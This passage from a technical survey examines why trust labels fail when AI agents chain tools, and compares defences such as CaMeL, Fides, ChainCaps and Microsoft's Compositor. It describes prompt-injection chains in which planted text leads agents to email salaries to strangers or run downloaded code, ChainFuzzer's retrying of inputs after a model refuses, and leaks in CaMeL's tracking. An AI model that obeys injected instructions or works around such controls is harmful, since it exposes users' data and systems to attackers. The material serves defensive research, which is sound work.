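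In *Trust a Few*, Mittal and Thakkar (2026) study a similar question for security protocols, which are fixed exchanges of messages. They define a protocol's trust as the assumptions it relies on, such as a key staying secret, so needing more trust is a disadvantage. For each possible attack, they list the assumptions that would each rule it out. In one protocol, B sends A a new number and A returns it signed. An attacker who has A's key can forge the reply, and one who has recorded an old reply can reuse it if B repeats a number. B must therefore assume that A's key is secret and the number is new.

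Their Theorem 7.2 covers two protocols that run together, provided that every attack on either one still works in the combination. The combination then needs at least all the assumptions that its parts need. Each attack has a list of assumptions, any one of which stops it, and an attack is minimal if its list contains no other attack's list. The combination needs no further assumptions exactly when the list for every minimal attack on it includes the whole list for some minimal attack on one of the parts. Any set of assumptions that stops the attack on the part then also stops the attack on the combination.

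Mittal and Thakkar work through three pairs of protocols. Two meet the condition. The third does not, and it requires more trust than its two protocols do separately, because an attacker can pass off messages from one as messages from the other.

Tools can be confused in the same way. Suppose one platform-built tool signs any document to show that it passed through the company, and another pays any invoice with the company's signature. Each tool could pass a review on its own, but an agent that uses both can sign a stranger's invoice and then pay it, which breaks integrity. The lowest-label rule would stop the payment if the invoice kept the stranger's low label, but not if the platform raised the label because of the signature.

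The cases compare as follows:

| Chain | Classes of the parts | What fails | Would the lowest-label rule catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official tools act on a poisoned web page | All highest | Integrity, then confidentiality | Yes, if the platform records the page's influence |
| A file reader and a mail sender | Both highest | Confidentiality | No, but secrecy labels could |
| A salary list and a staff directory | Both harmless alone | Confidentiality | No, and nor would ordinary secrecy labels |
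| Two connected computers | Both adequate alone | Confidentiality | No, because the attacker has made a label false |
| Two machines that announce odd or even | Both certified | Confidentiality | No, but strict secrecy labels could |
| A signing tool and a payment tool | Both highest | Integrity | Only if the signature doesn't raise the label |

### How common such failures are

Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) report the largest count in *ChainFuzzer*. They tested 20 popular open-source agent programs with 998 tools. They assumed that an attacker couldn't change the tools, so every failure involved tools working as built. They confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 programs. Of these, 302 needed more than one tool and 63 needed only one.

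In a typical chain, a user asks an agent to find a patch for a bug, and the agent searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. Each step is reasonable for the task, but together they let a stranger's code run on the user's computer. No private data has to be involved, so an agent can be at risk without all three parts of the trifecta.

ChainFuzzer finds such chains by first looking for tools whose inputs can reach a dangerous operation, such as running a command or querying a database. It then works backwards to other tools that could supply those inputs, either directly or through a saved file. A language model discards implausible chains, and ChainFuzzer rewrites the user's request until the agent follows the chain five times in a row. It then inserts a hostile input and checks whether it reaches the dangerous operation. If the agent's model refuses, ChainFuzzer changes the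 form of the input and tries again.

The result shows that testing tools one at a time misses many real problems. But the 83% figure (302 of 365) probably overstates the share of separate faults that involve several tools. The search found only 199 tools with a dangerous operation, so some tools must account for more than one vulnerability. If three chains lead to the same command runner, they may count as three vulnerabilities even though fixing that one tool would remove them all.

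In 140 cases the hostile input came from outside content, such as a web page, and the lowest-label rule could have stopped these attacks if the platform had labelled the content correctly. In the other 225, it came from the user. Such attacks are a danger when the agent runs on a company's servers and a customer tries to misuse it, but a monitor like Chinaei's, which ranks the user's messages above all tool output, would let them through.

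In *STAC*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) also studied attacks by the user. They built 483 cases in which every tool call except the last looks harmless. With up to three attempts at the final step, the attacks succeeded an average of 91.2% of the time across eight models. The rate was much lower in a more realistic test with real MCP tools, where the attacker knew the tools' definitions but not what data they held. On those 32 tasks, attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 35.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% when the attacker hadn't prepared a chain in advance.

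Chaining explains only part of the higher figure. On 390 of the cases, a single request for the final action succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full chain. The researchers had also written the earlier steps into the conversation, so the tested agents could not refuse them. All eight models are now old, and current ones may refuse more of the final requests.

Spera reports that 42.6% of 900 recorded agent tasks from two public collections contain a step that needs several capabilities at once. The three-capability example has this structure too, but most such steps are harmless. In the Paris example, an agent needs both a flight and a hotel booking before it can produce an itinerary. Spera states that the figure doesn't count safety incidents. Software identified most of these steps, and people checked only a tenth of the tasks.

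These studies show that harmful chains made only of highly trusted tools are easy to find in popular software when someone looks for them. None of the studies measures how often agents do harm with such chains in ordinary use.

### Gaps in policy or failures of trust

A defender of the lowest-class rule could reply that many of these cases have little to do with trust. Schneider and colleagues describe the threat as policy violations that emerge when authorised calls combine, not as a particular adversary. When the agent emails the salaries to the wrong list, `read_file` and `send_email` are both classed correctly. The company failed to enforce a rule about who may receive salaries, and reviewing the tools again wouldn't have changed that.

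This is a fair description of the salary leak, so a company worried about these leaks should focus on rules for its data, because better evidence about its tools won't prevent such leaks.

But the reply doesn't make the lowest-class rule a reliable way to decide whether a chain may run. If a tool's class means only that the tool behaves as documented, the minimum is correct, because every tool in the chain does behave as documented, but the platform still can't tell whether to let the chain run. Platforms that use classes to grant permissions take a class to mean that the tool may act without further approval. The minimum then determines whether the chain may run, and the salary leak shows that this result can be wrong.

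In other cases, a policy existed and every part complied with it. Spera's model explicitly forbids f, and neither u₁ nor u₂ alone violates that rule. In the cascade example, each computer met the US government's written requirements for it. In the Antigravity demonstration, a stranger chose actions the user had never asked for, which is a failure of trust.

The objection is stronger against ChainFuzzer's count. A tool that runs any command it receives could be considered badly designed, whatever comes before it in the chain. A platform could put all such tools in the lowest class, and the lowest-class rule would then flag every chain that ends in one. But coding agents need to run commands, so nearly every coding session would end up in the lowest class, even those where the agent only runs the user's own tests on the user's own code.

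## Chains that deserve more trust than their least trusted tool

The lowest-class rule can also be too strict. Suppose a user asks an agent to prove a theorem, and the agent calls a new prover from an unknown developer. The rule then puts the chain in the lowest class, whatever the agent does next. But if a small, trusted program checks every step of the proof and accepts it, the user can rely on the theorem even if the prover's developer is dishonest.

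Security researchers call it an endorsement when data passes some check and the platform then deliberately gives it a higher trust label than the lowest-label rule would.

### An untrusted prover and a trusted checker

In the proof language Lean, a checker called the kernel takes a statement and a proof and determines whether the proof establishes the statement. According to *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026), the kernel has only about 5,000 lines of code, so people can realistically audit it. The prover, which searches for proofs, can be arbitrarily large and unreliable. *Trace-Tree Magmas* (2026) explains that an untrusted search may find nothing or submit a proof that fails, but it can't make a false theorem pass the kernel.

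The lowest-label rule would still give the theorem a low label, because the prover influenced the file that the kernel checked. But if the user chose the statement, the prover could affect only whether a valid proof was found.

When Lean accepts a proof, that raises the trust label of only one claim, that the formal statement follows from the permitted axioms (the assumptions Lean takes as given). It doesn't show that the statement is the theorem the user wanted. If the agent adds an assumption that can never hold when it translates the user's question into Lean, the prover can return a valid proof of something useless. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a project in which an AI assistant helped write the Lean code, but the researchers compared the formal statements with the original results themselves.

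Another protection is to prevent the agent from writing the statement to be proved. *LARK* (2026) describes a system that checks AI-written programs for graphics processors. Its trusted part generates the theorem from the task's fixed specification, so the agent can't substitute an easier one.

False axioms cause a different problem. The system in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (2026) turns tool results into axioms and has Lean check what follows from them. If a web page gave a false salary benchmark, such a system could correctly prove from it that the company pays below the benchmark, and the conclusion would still be false.

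The proof also doesn't show what else the prover did. The prover's developer received the statement, so any confidential information in it has already left the company.

Few agent tasks have a checker this good. A short program can recompute the totals in a salary summary, but it can't confirm that the summary is fair.

### Two votes out of three

When nothing can check an answer directly, an agent can ask several sources and take the majority. Suppose three sources each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The vote is wrong if exactly two sources are wrong or if all three are:

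3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028

The vote is therefore wrong 2.8% of the time, compared with 10% for each source alone. A chain that needs every tool to work correctly can't be more reliable than its worst tool, but a vote can still be right when one source is wrong.

If one company owns all three sources, or all three copy the same database, they may make the same errors at the same time, which brings the error rate back to 10%. The gain also disappears if just two of them share their data, because those two always agree and so decide the vote.

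*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) gives a model for errors that overlap only partly. It measures the overlap by a correlation ρ, which is 0 when errors are independent and approaches 1 when they always coincide. Three voters are then worth 3 / (1 + 2ρ) independent ones. For sources that are each right 90% of the time, the model gives these results:

| Correlation of errors | Equivalent number of independent voters | How often the vote is wrong |
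|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 6.2% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 8.8% |
| Close to 1 | About 1 | About 10% |

The researchers applied the model to trading predictions by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The correlation between the three models was 0.96, so together they were worth about 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, but would have been right 64.9% of the time if their errors had been independent. A different company built each model, but that was not enough to make their errors independent.

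Other studies also find that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports more overlap between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, though part of that gap may come from weaker models outvoting the best one. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that shared errors leave even a large committee with some error, so adding voters doesn't solve the problem.

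An attacker can also create the overlap on purpose. One account uploaded 677 malicious skills to ClawHub, and an attacker needs to control only two of three sources to decide a vote. A platform should therefore count votes only after it has evidence of who owns each source and where that source gets its data. Even then, an attacker may find one input that misleads every voter. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) checked both a web page's code and a screenshot, but one of the researchers' attacks still got past both checks.

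### Answers too narrow for instructions

An agent can also restrict the form of an untrusted result. If it needs a meeting date from a stranger's email, a separate model can read the email and return only the date. The date may be wrong, but it can't contain an instruction to forward the salary table.

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) built three agents that each use two models. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and can pass only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list to a privileged model, which chooses the agent's actions. Lists of values must be short because a long list of numbers could encode a message.

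The shopping agent received two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review, one for how strongly the review supported the product and one for its relevance. The calendar agent received meeting times from a fixed set of slots. The bug-fixing agent received the type of bug and the files and line numbers that might be involved.

| Agent | Tasks completed without the defence | Tasks completed with it | Successful attacks without it | Successful attacks with it |
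|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The bug-fixing agent lost so much because bug reports explain the problem in prose, which the narrow format discards. The researchers tested each agent with one fixed attack text, so the zeros alone would be weak evidence. The better reason for confidence is that no attacker's text reaches the privileged model.

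As with ACE, a false value of the right type still gets through. A seller can write fake reviews that earn high scores, and Jacob and colleagues don't claim to prevent this. A format that allows only numbers can still let through a false account number, which is enough to commit fraud. A narrow format therefore justifies a higher label only if the user could accept any value it allows.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, express this limit in bits. If an agent endorses one of *n* fixed values, an attacker can exert at most log₂ *n* bits of influence, although they haven't yet proved this bound formally for their design. An agent that sorts emails into four categories gives a sender up to two bits. But twenty endorsed yes-or-no answers give up to twenty bits, enough to choose among more than a million combinations, so a platform has to limit the total as well as each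 answer.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

Jacob and colleagues extended the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. In the original version, the quarantined model's output reaches the privileged model only as a variable name, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without seeing the contents.

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, develops this pattern into a complete system. Like ACE's planner, the privileged model writes a Python program from the user's request. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and applies a policy before each tool call. To get information from untrusted text, the program calls the quarantined model, which has no tools.

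In the salary task, the program would open the spreadsheet, fetch the web page, have the quarantined model write the summary, and email it to the list the user named. Hidden instructions on the page could distort the summary, but they couldn't add a recipient or a second email. The choice of actions therefore deserves as much trust as the user's request, even with a stranger's page in the chain, but the text of the summary deserves less.

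The strict policies that provide this protection also prevent much legitimate work. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give CaMeL's reported completion rate on AgentDojo as 67%, and attribute many of the failures to a policy that treats all untrusted data as equally risky. Later tests found lower rates. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the researchers' own system. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks, and it completed 37.5% with its policies on and about 67% to 71% with them off, depending on the model. These tests used different models and setups, so they don't establish a single figure for how much legitimate work is lost.

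The banking tests also help explain why attack rates on such benchmarks are so low. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool call that the program for the user's task would never contain. Fixing the plan in advance was generally enough to defeat those attacks, so only the other 47 combinations really tested the labels and policies.

Garby and colleagues also found leaks in CaMeL's tracking. In a simplified version of one example, a program sets a public variable to "rich" and changes it only if the user's balance is below a threshold. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only when the program changes it. If the balance is high, the variable stays public and the program can email "rich" to an attacker. The second leak comes from the loop that restarts failed programs, because that loop runs outside the tracked interpreter. Whether a policy blocked an attempt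 can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal the secret bit by bit.

One response is to verify more in advance. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds checks on the plan before it runs. Garby and colleagues wrote their own interpreter in Lean and proved that secret inputs can't affect public outputs, except by affecting whether the program finishes.

### When one protected agent instructs another

CaMeL's protection can fail when agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three CaMeL agents. One queried a database, one sent messages, and an orchestrator instructed the other two. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to go to Julie on Slack, but the researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

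The first two plans were unaffected because neither the database agent's planner nor the orchestrator's read the data. But the orchestrator then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treats such requests as coming from its user. This handoff in effect endorsed the text without any check, so the messaging agent's planner read the planted instruction as part of a trusted request and added the email.

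Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving each agent separate inputs for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the fix.

On a separate set of multi-agent tasks, protecting each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the fix lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. The researchers ran CaMeL without data policies, so the full loss could be larger. Still, the results suggest that stronger models can work within a fixed plan more easily.

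### Whether people read what they approve

Approval by a person is also an endorsement. When a user clicks "approve", the agent is allowed to take an action that it couldn't take based on its data alone. This is reasonable if the user understands the action, but the evidence on whether users do is discouraging.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). That figure is hard to interpret because most of the commands are probably safe. In a more informative controlled test, a research company working for Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

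Anthropic was arguing for its own automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had less to lose in a test environment than on their own projects. But the decline over a session fits other evidence. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or deadlines rather than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the command's effect clear.

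A careful user can also approve the wrong thing. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes a web page with a button labelled "Save draft" that transfers money to a criminal. An approval prompt based on the label matches what the user asked for, so the user approves. When the prompt instead shows the transfer, the recipient and the amount, and that all three came from the page, the user refuses.

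Approval should therefore raise trust only in what the prompt showed. In the salary task, if the prompt shows only the name of a distribution list, the user can't see who is on it. A platform can also limit an approval to a single use for one exact message and recipient, as *Agent libOS* (2026) does for releases of restricted data.

Asking users for approval less often may help too. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than individual commands. But a user may reject a plan because it suits the task poorly, so the rejection rate doesn't show that users would notice a dangerous step.

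### Who controls the endorsement

Every endorsement gives an attacker a chance to raise the label of bad data. With endorsements, the lowest-label rule guarantees only that low-labelled data passed through an endorsement before influencing a high-labelled action. If the endorsement's check was poor, the rule passes the false label down the chain.

Garby and colleagues' banking agent shows both the benefit and the danger of endorsement. Its planner can choose in advance to endorse a particular value, such as the account number in a bill the user wants to pay. Using Qwen3.7-plus, the agent completed 75% of the tasks with endorsement and 62.5% without it. Across three models, only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent blocked the attack when it ran without endorsement.

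Research on information flow offers a partial answer, which is to keep attackers from controlling the step that changes a label. Robust declassification applies this to secrets. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real–Ideal Paradigm* (2026) defines it as requiring that an attacker who interferes with a program learn no more than one who only observes it. Suppose a company lets its agent publish the median salary of a department. If a stranger's email can influence which department the agent picks, the stranger can choose one with a single employee and learn that person's pay. The company must therefore prevent untrusted data from influencing either what the agent releases or whether it releases it.

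Data that needs endorsing always comes from an untrusted party, but that party must not decide which data the platform endorses, when, or after what check. The proof checker meets this condition if the user sets the statement to be proved and the trusted program checks the proof. The two-agent transfer in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test failed it because any text in the summary automatically became part of a trusted request.

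Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017), in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, add a condition called transparent endorsement, which lets a program endorse data only if whoever supplied it could read it. Their example is a sealed-bid auction. Bob receives Alice's bid in a form he can't read, but he can still submit "Alice's bid plus one". If the auctioneer endorses this as Bob's own bid, Bob wins by the smallest possible margin. Under the new condition, the auctioneer would have to refuse the bid because Bob couldn't read it.

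The same trick could work in the salary task. Suppose `summarize` runs in a sandbox, so its developer can't see the spreadsheet, and it returns a staff count that the agent will publish. A hostile `summarize` could return a number that encodes someone's salary. If the platform endorsed the number because it had the right format and then published it, the developer could decode the salary. Robust declassification alone may not prevent this. The version in *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2021) doesn't cover programs that first endorse a value an attacker may have influenced and then release it. Cecchetti and colleagues designed a small programming language and proved that it enforces both conditions.

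One mistaken endorsement can also lead to others. In Garby and colleagues' system, code that an agent writes under the influence of untrusted text can't endorse anything, because it runs with a low label. But if the agent has already endorsed that text by mistake, the new code runs as trusted and can endorse more. Garby and colleagues suggest permanently marking every endorsed value and refusing to endorse a marked value again. They haven't yet defined precisely what this achieves.

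It wouldn't have stopped the two fraudulent payments. The agent decided to endorse the file's contents before reading them, based only on the user's request, and endorsed them only once, so the attacker couldn't influence the decision. The attacker controlled only what the file said, and the user had asked the agent to follow the file.

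## Composition rules that hold, and the conditions they need

The lowest-class rule lets some harmful chains through and blocks some useful ones. Its idea that restrictions should add up as a chain grows works better when a platform applies it to something more specific than a tool's class. ChainCaps limits where each piece of data may go. Microsoft's Dynamic Security Control Compositor combines the security policies of all the tools in a session. Fides labels data by who may read it and whether strangers could have influenced it.

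### The sinks a value may still reach

ChainCaps is a proxy, a program that relays every tool call between the agent and the servers. It gives each value a budget, the set of sinks the value may still reach. Jiang and colleagues write each permission in a budget as an operation with a scope, such as writing files in a particular folder. A budget with a broad permission also includes every narrower permission that it covers.

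The budgets come from manifests, which are machine-readable statements of what each tool reads, what it does and what it may pass on. A value *v* that enters from a source *o* gets that source's initial budget:

B(v) = Init(o)

When a tool *t* turns the inputs x₁ to xₖ into an output *y*, the transfer rule applies:

B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

Pass(t) is the largest budget that the manifest allows for the tool's output, and ∩ means that only permissions found in every set remain.

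The sink rule applies before any call with an outside effect. ChainCaps works out which permission the call needs, Req(t, a), from the tool *t* and its arguments *a*. It allows the call only if every value that contributed to the arguments has that permission:

Req(t, a) ∈ B(x) for every contributing value x

The proxy can't determine which parts of the context led the model to write an argument, so it also keeps a budget for the context as a whole. That budget shrinks whenever a more restricted value enters the context, and it applies to everything the model writes afterwards.

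In the salary task, suppose the spreadsheet may only be displayed to the user, while the web page may be displayed or emailed. `summarize` may pass on data for either purpose.

| Step | What ChainCaps computes |
|---|---|
| `read_file` returns the spreadsheet | {display} |
| `fetch_url` returns the web page | {display, email} |
| `summarize` combines the two | {display, email} ∩ {display} ∩ {display, email} = {display} |
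| The agent shows the summary to the user | The call needs "display", so it goes ahead |
| The agent calls `send_email` | The call needs "email", so ChainCaps blocks it |

To release the summary anyway, someone has to issue a signed token that works once, for that request and that source data.

The third step treats `summarize` as a tool that only transforms text. If its manifest correctly stated that it sends its input to the developer's server, the call would need a permission that the spreadsheet lacks. ChainCaps would then block the call before the salaries left the company.

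### Why a chain can't gain permissions

Jiang and colleagues prove that tools in a chain can't add permissions. If ChainCaps allows a call without a release token, every source that contributed to the call's arguments had the necessary permission in its initial budget.

The proof follows the same steps as the one for the lowest-label rule, with sets in place of levels. A value taken directly from a source has that source's initial budget, and a tool's output keeps only the permissions that all its inputs have, so no value can gain a permission that one of its original sources lacked. The context budget can only remove further permissions. If the sink rule allows a call, every contributing value has the permission the call needs, and so does every original source.

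The theorem holds even if a tool rewrites the data completely, since the budget doesn't depend on the text. But it covers only sources that the proxy tracks. If `summarize` added material from a confidential customer file without the proxy recording it, the summary wouldn't carry that file's restrictions. The theorem also takes the initial budgets as given. If someone has marked the spreadsheet as free to email, ChainCaps will let the agent email it.

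### How ChainCaps did in tests

Jiang and colleagues tested 56 attacks and 26 harmless tasks on five models, with three runs of each. Without ChainCaps, the agents completed all the harmless tasks.

| Model | Successful attacks without ChainCaps | Successful attacks with it | Harmless tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
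| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0.0% | 96% |

The researchers chose tasks that focus on harmful combinations, so the rates without ChainCaps don't describe ordinary use. The models are also no longer current. Most of the attacks that still worked moved data where the proxy couldn't monitor it, for example when the agent wrote a script and ran it later, or passed data between commands in a shell.

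The figures for harmless tasks probably also overstate how well ChainCaps performs. It wrongly blocked 45% of a separate set of difficult harmless tasks. Resetting the context budget between tasks reduced this to 20%, but a reset is safe only if nothing from the old task stays in the model's context.

The quality of the manifests made the largest difference. In one comparison, ChainCaps blocked every attack and let all the harmless work through when experts wrote the manifests. With manifests written by people following a checklist, it blocked 90.9% of the attacks. With naive manifests, it blocked only 27.3%, and half of the harmless work failed.

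### One policy for the whole session

Before starting work, the agent requests the tools it needs, and the Compositor either combines their policies into one policy for the whole session or refuses the set. In Schneider and colleagues' design, each tool's policy specifies the most sensitive class of data the tool handles (Public, Internal, Confidential or Restricted), whether that data must stay inside the organisation, and whether the tool sends data out. It also specifies the network zones where the tool may run, a maximum session length, and a setting of ALLOW, RESTRICT or DENY for each relevant control in a NIST security catalogue.

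The Compositor combines these policies in four steps:

1. It rejects contradictions, such as a tool whose data must stay inside combined with one that operates on the public internet.
2. For each security control, it takes the strictest setting that any of the tools gives it.
3. It gives the session the highest data class among the tools, and applies any ban on sending data out to all of them. It rejects the session if a tool that sends data out would share it with Confidential or Restricted data, or if the tools have no network zone in common.
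4. It compares the strictest control settings with the combined data flow. If the session includes data above Public and a tool that sends data out, a DENY on a control that governs the organisation's boundary leads to rejection.

In clearance mode, the default, step 3 also requires every tool to have clearance for the session's highest data class. Taint mode drops this requirement, but a tool's output keeps the higher class. Clearance mode would reject the earlier chain of a Confidential database and an Internal planning tool, while taint mode would allow it and treat the plan as Confidential.

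Every step takes a maximum, a minimum or an intersection, so adding a tool can never loosen the combined policy. But the new tool may complete a harmful combination that none of the policies describes, so Schneider and colleagues are too optimistic when they conclude that someone who adds a tool to an approved chain needs to review only the new tool's contribution.

The researchers tried all the pairs and triples they could form from 16 policies, which govern 32 tools.

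| Combination | Number | Blocked in clearance mode | Blocked in taint mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of policies | 120 | 79.2% | 42.5% |
| Triples of policies | 560 | 95.5% | 60.5% |

These rates depend heavily on the collection of tools. In clearance mode, 91 of the 95 blocked pairs failed because the two tools handled different classes of data. The email tool's policy was incompatible with every other policy in both modes, so an agent could never read a file and then email it, even if the file was public.

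A second phase tracks the files that the agent actually opens and ends the session if the agent then tries to send protected data out. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent queries a shareable product catalogue and posts a summary to Slack, and the second phase lets it finish because it accessed only public data. But the first phase's rules would have stopped this session from starting, because the database tool is rated Confidential and the Slack tool sends data out. The first phase rates tools by the most sensitive data they might handle, so it blocks harmless work that the second phase would have allowed.

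### Three tools that fit together only in pairs

The Compositor intersects the network zones of all the tools at once, so it rejects the earlier set of three tools, in which every pair shares a zone but no single zone allows all three.

If no pair of tools exceeds a limit, the highest value among all three doesn't either, so checking pairs is enough for a rule that takes the maximum. In taint mode, however, step 4 can produce a problem that no pair shows, because it requires three conditions that may come from three different tools. Schneider and colleagues describe zones as the only part of their method where this can happen. Suppose the first tool posts public messages outside the company, the second reads Internal notes, and the third handles only public data but has a DENY on the boundary control. The first two have no DENY, the first and third have no data above Public, and the second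 and third can't send anything out, so only the full set meets all three conditions.

Neither problem arose in the experiment. Every blocked triple already contained a blocked pair, so triples were blocked at a higher rate only because each has three pairs, any of which can be blocked.

### Fides and its two labels

Fides, which Microsoft researchers presented in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, gives each value an integrity label and a confidentiality label. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted and follows the lowest-label rule. The confidentiality label can be public or secret, or it can be the set of people who may read the value. When Fides combines values, only people who may read all of them may read the result.

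Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with an agent that answers Alex's email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has asked about them. Once the agent has read both messages, anything it writes has the label

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

so the agent can't send Marco the figures without Alex's approval. By the same rule, it would also need approval to answer Priya, even if the reply only repeated what she had written.

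Fides checks calls against two basic policies. The first requires an action with consequences to be trusted, meaning that nothing untrusted influenced the decision to take it or the arguments the policy covers. The second allows a call that sends data only if every recipient may read that data.

A platform can require both policies for a tool that sends data, or accept either one. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) accept either in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, because they consider a release deliberate if the user asked for it in a trusted context. This choice determines whether Fides stops the salary leak that needs no attacker. If the user asks the agent to email the spreadsheet to a list, the request and the spreadsheet are both trusted, so the email passes the first policy no matter who is on the list. Only a platform that requires the recipient check would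 catch the mistake.

Fides stores untrusted tool results in variables, as CaMeL does, so that they don't restrict everything that follows. It can also have a quarantined model process them. Unlike CaMeL, Fides lets the planning model open a variable and accept the stricter label. The agent can then handle tasks in which the next step depends on what a message contains, but it can do less afterwards.

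The researchers tested Fides on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without policies, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. With the policies on, none achieved anything the policies forbade. The share of ordinary tasks completed was as follows:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
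| Fides with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted text let the agent complete many of the tasks it had lost, except in travel, where GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks.

Part of the reason no attacks succeeded is how the researchers assigned labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels covered every route the benchmark tested. A company labelling its own data doesn't know which fields future attacks will use.

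The formal guarantee also covers only the data an agent passes along, not what an outsider can infer from its behaviour. Suppose an agent orders a gift basket for an employee whenever their salary passes a threshold. The order contains no salary data, but anyone who sees it learns something about the employee's pay.

### Single labels and sets of sinks

Jiang and colleagues argue that a single label per value is a poor fit for policies about sinks. Suppose a platform has three sinks: displaying data, emailing it and saving it to a shared folder. One document may only be displayed or emailed, and another may only be displayed or saved. A single scale from less to more restricted has to rank one document at least as high as the other. But neither set of permissions contains the other, so any ranking would allow a forbidden use or block a permitted one.

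In general, *m* independent sinks give 2ᵐ possible sets of permissions. A label system that distinguishes all of them needs at least 2ᵐ labels, which is at least 1,024 labels for ten sinks. A budget needs only *m* yes-or-no entries, one for each sink.

A label can itself be a set. A label with ten yes-or-no entries has 1,024 possible values, and Denning's theory does not require classes to be ranked in a single order. The reader sets in Fides combine by intersection, exactly as ChainCaps budgets do. *APPA* pairs a set of readers with a trust level and combines labels by taking the intersection of the sets and the minimum of the levels. *Language-Based Agent Control* uses labels that record both who may observe data and which sources influenced it. A ChainCaps budget is therefore another label of this richer type, and Jiang and colleagues accept that rich label systems can express many such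 policies.

The remaining choice, between a set of readers and a set of permitted operations, is a matter of convenience. A set of readers is more natural for an email, because the platform can look up who is on the list today. Running a command or writing to a folder has no particular reader, so a set of permitted operations is easier to define.

Jiang and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks against ChainCaps and a version of Fides they had built themselves, which used a single scale of labels instead of reader sets. On the recordings from Claude Sonnet 4, ChainCaps blocked 58.9% of the attacks and their version of Fides blocked 16.7%. The result supports using sets rather than a single scale, but it doesn't show how ChainCaps compares with the original Fides.

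### The rules applied to the earlier counterexamples

The table shows what each system would do with chains from the previous two sections, assuming correct manifests and labels.

| Chain | Right outcome | ChainCaps | Compositor | Fides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent emails the salaries to a list that includes people who may not see them | Block | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks if it must check recipients |
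| A poisoned web page gets official tools to email the salaries to a stranger | Block | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| One tool signs a stranger's invoice and another pays it | Block | Blocks if the invoice's budget excludes payments | Has no rule for this | Blocks, unless the signature makes the invoice trusted |
| Two redaction tools each miss something | Block | Blocks, unless someone releases each result | Blocks, unless someone lowers the class | Blocks, unless someone releases each result |
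| Two connected machines announce odd or even | Block | Blocks, but also blocks either machine alone | Blocks, but also blocks either machine alone | Blocks, but also blocks either machine alone |
| A consultant gets the salary list and the staff directory | Block | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| The agent emails the summary only to people who may see salaries | Allow | Allows if the budget names them | Blocks | Allows if it checks only recipients |
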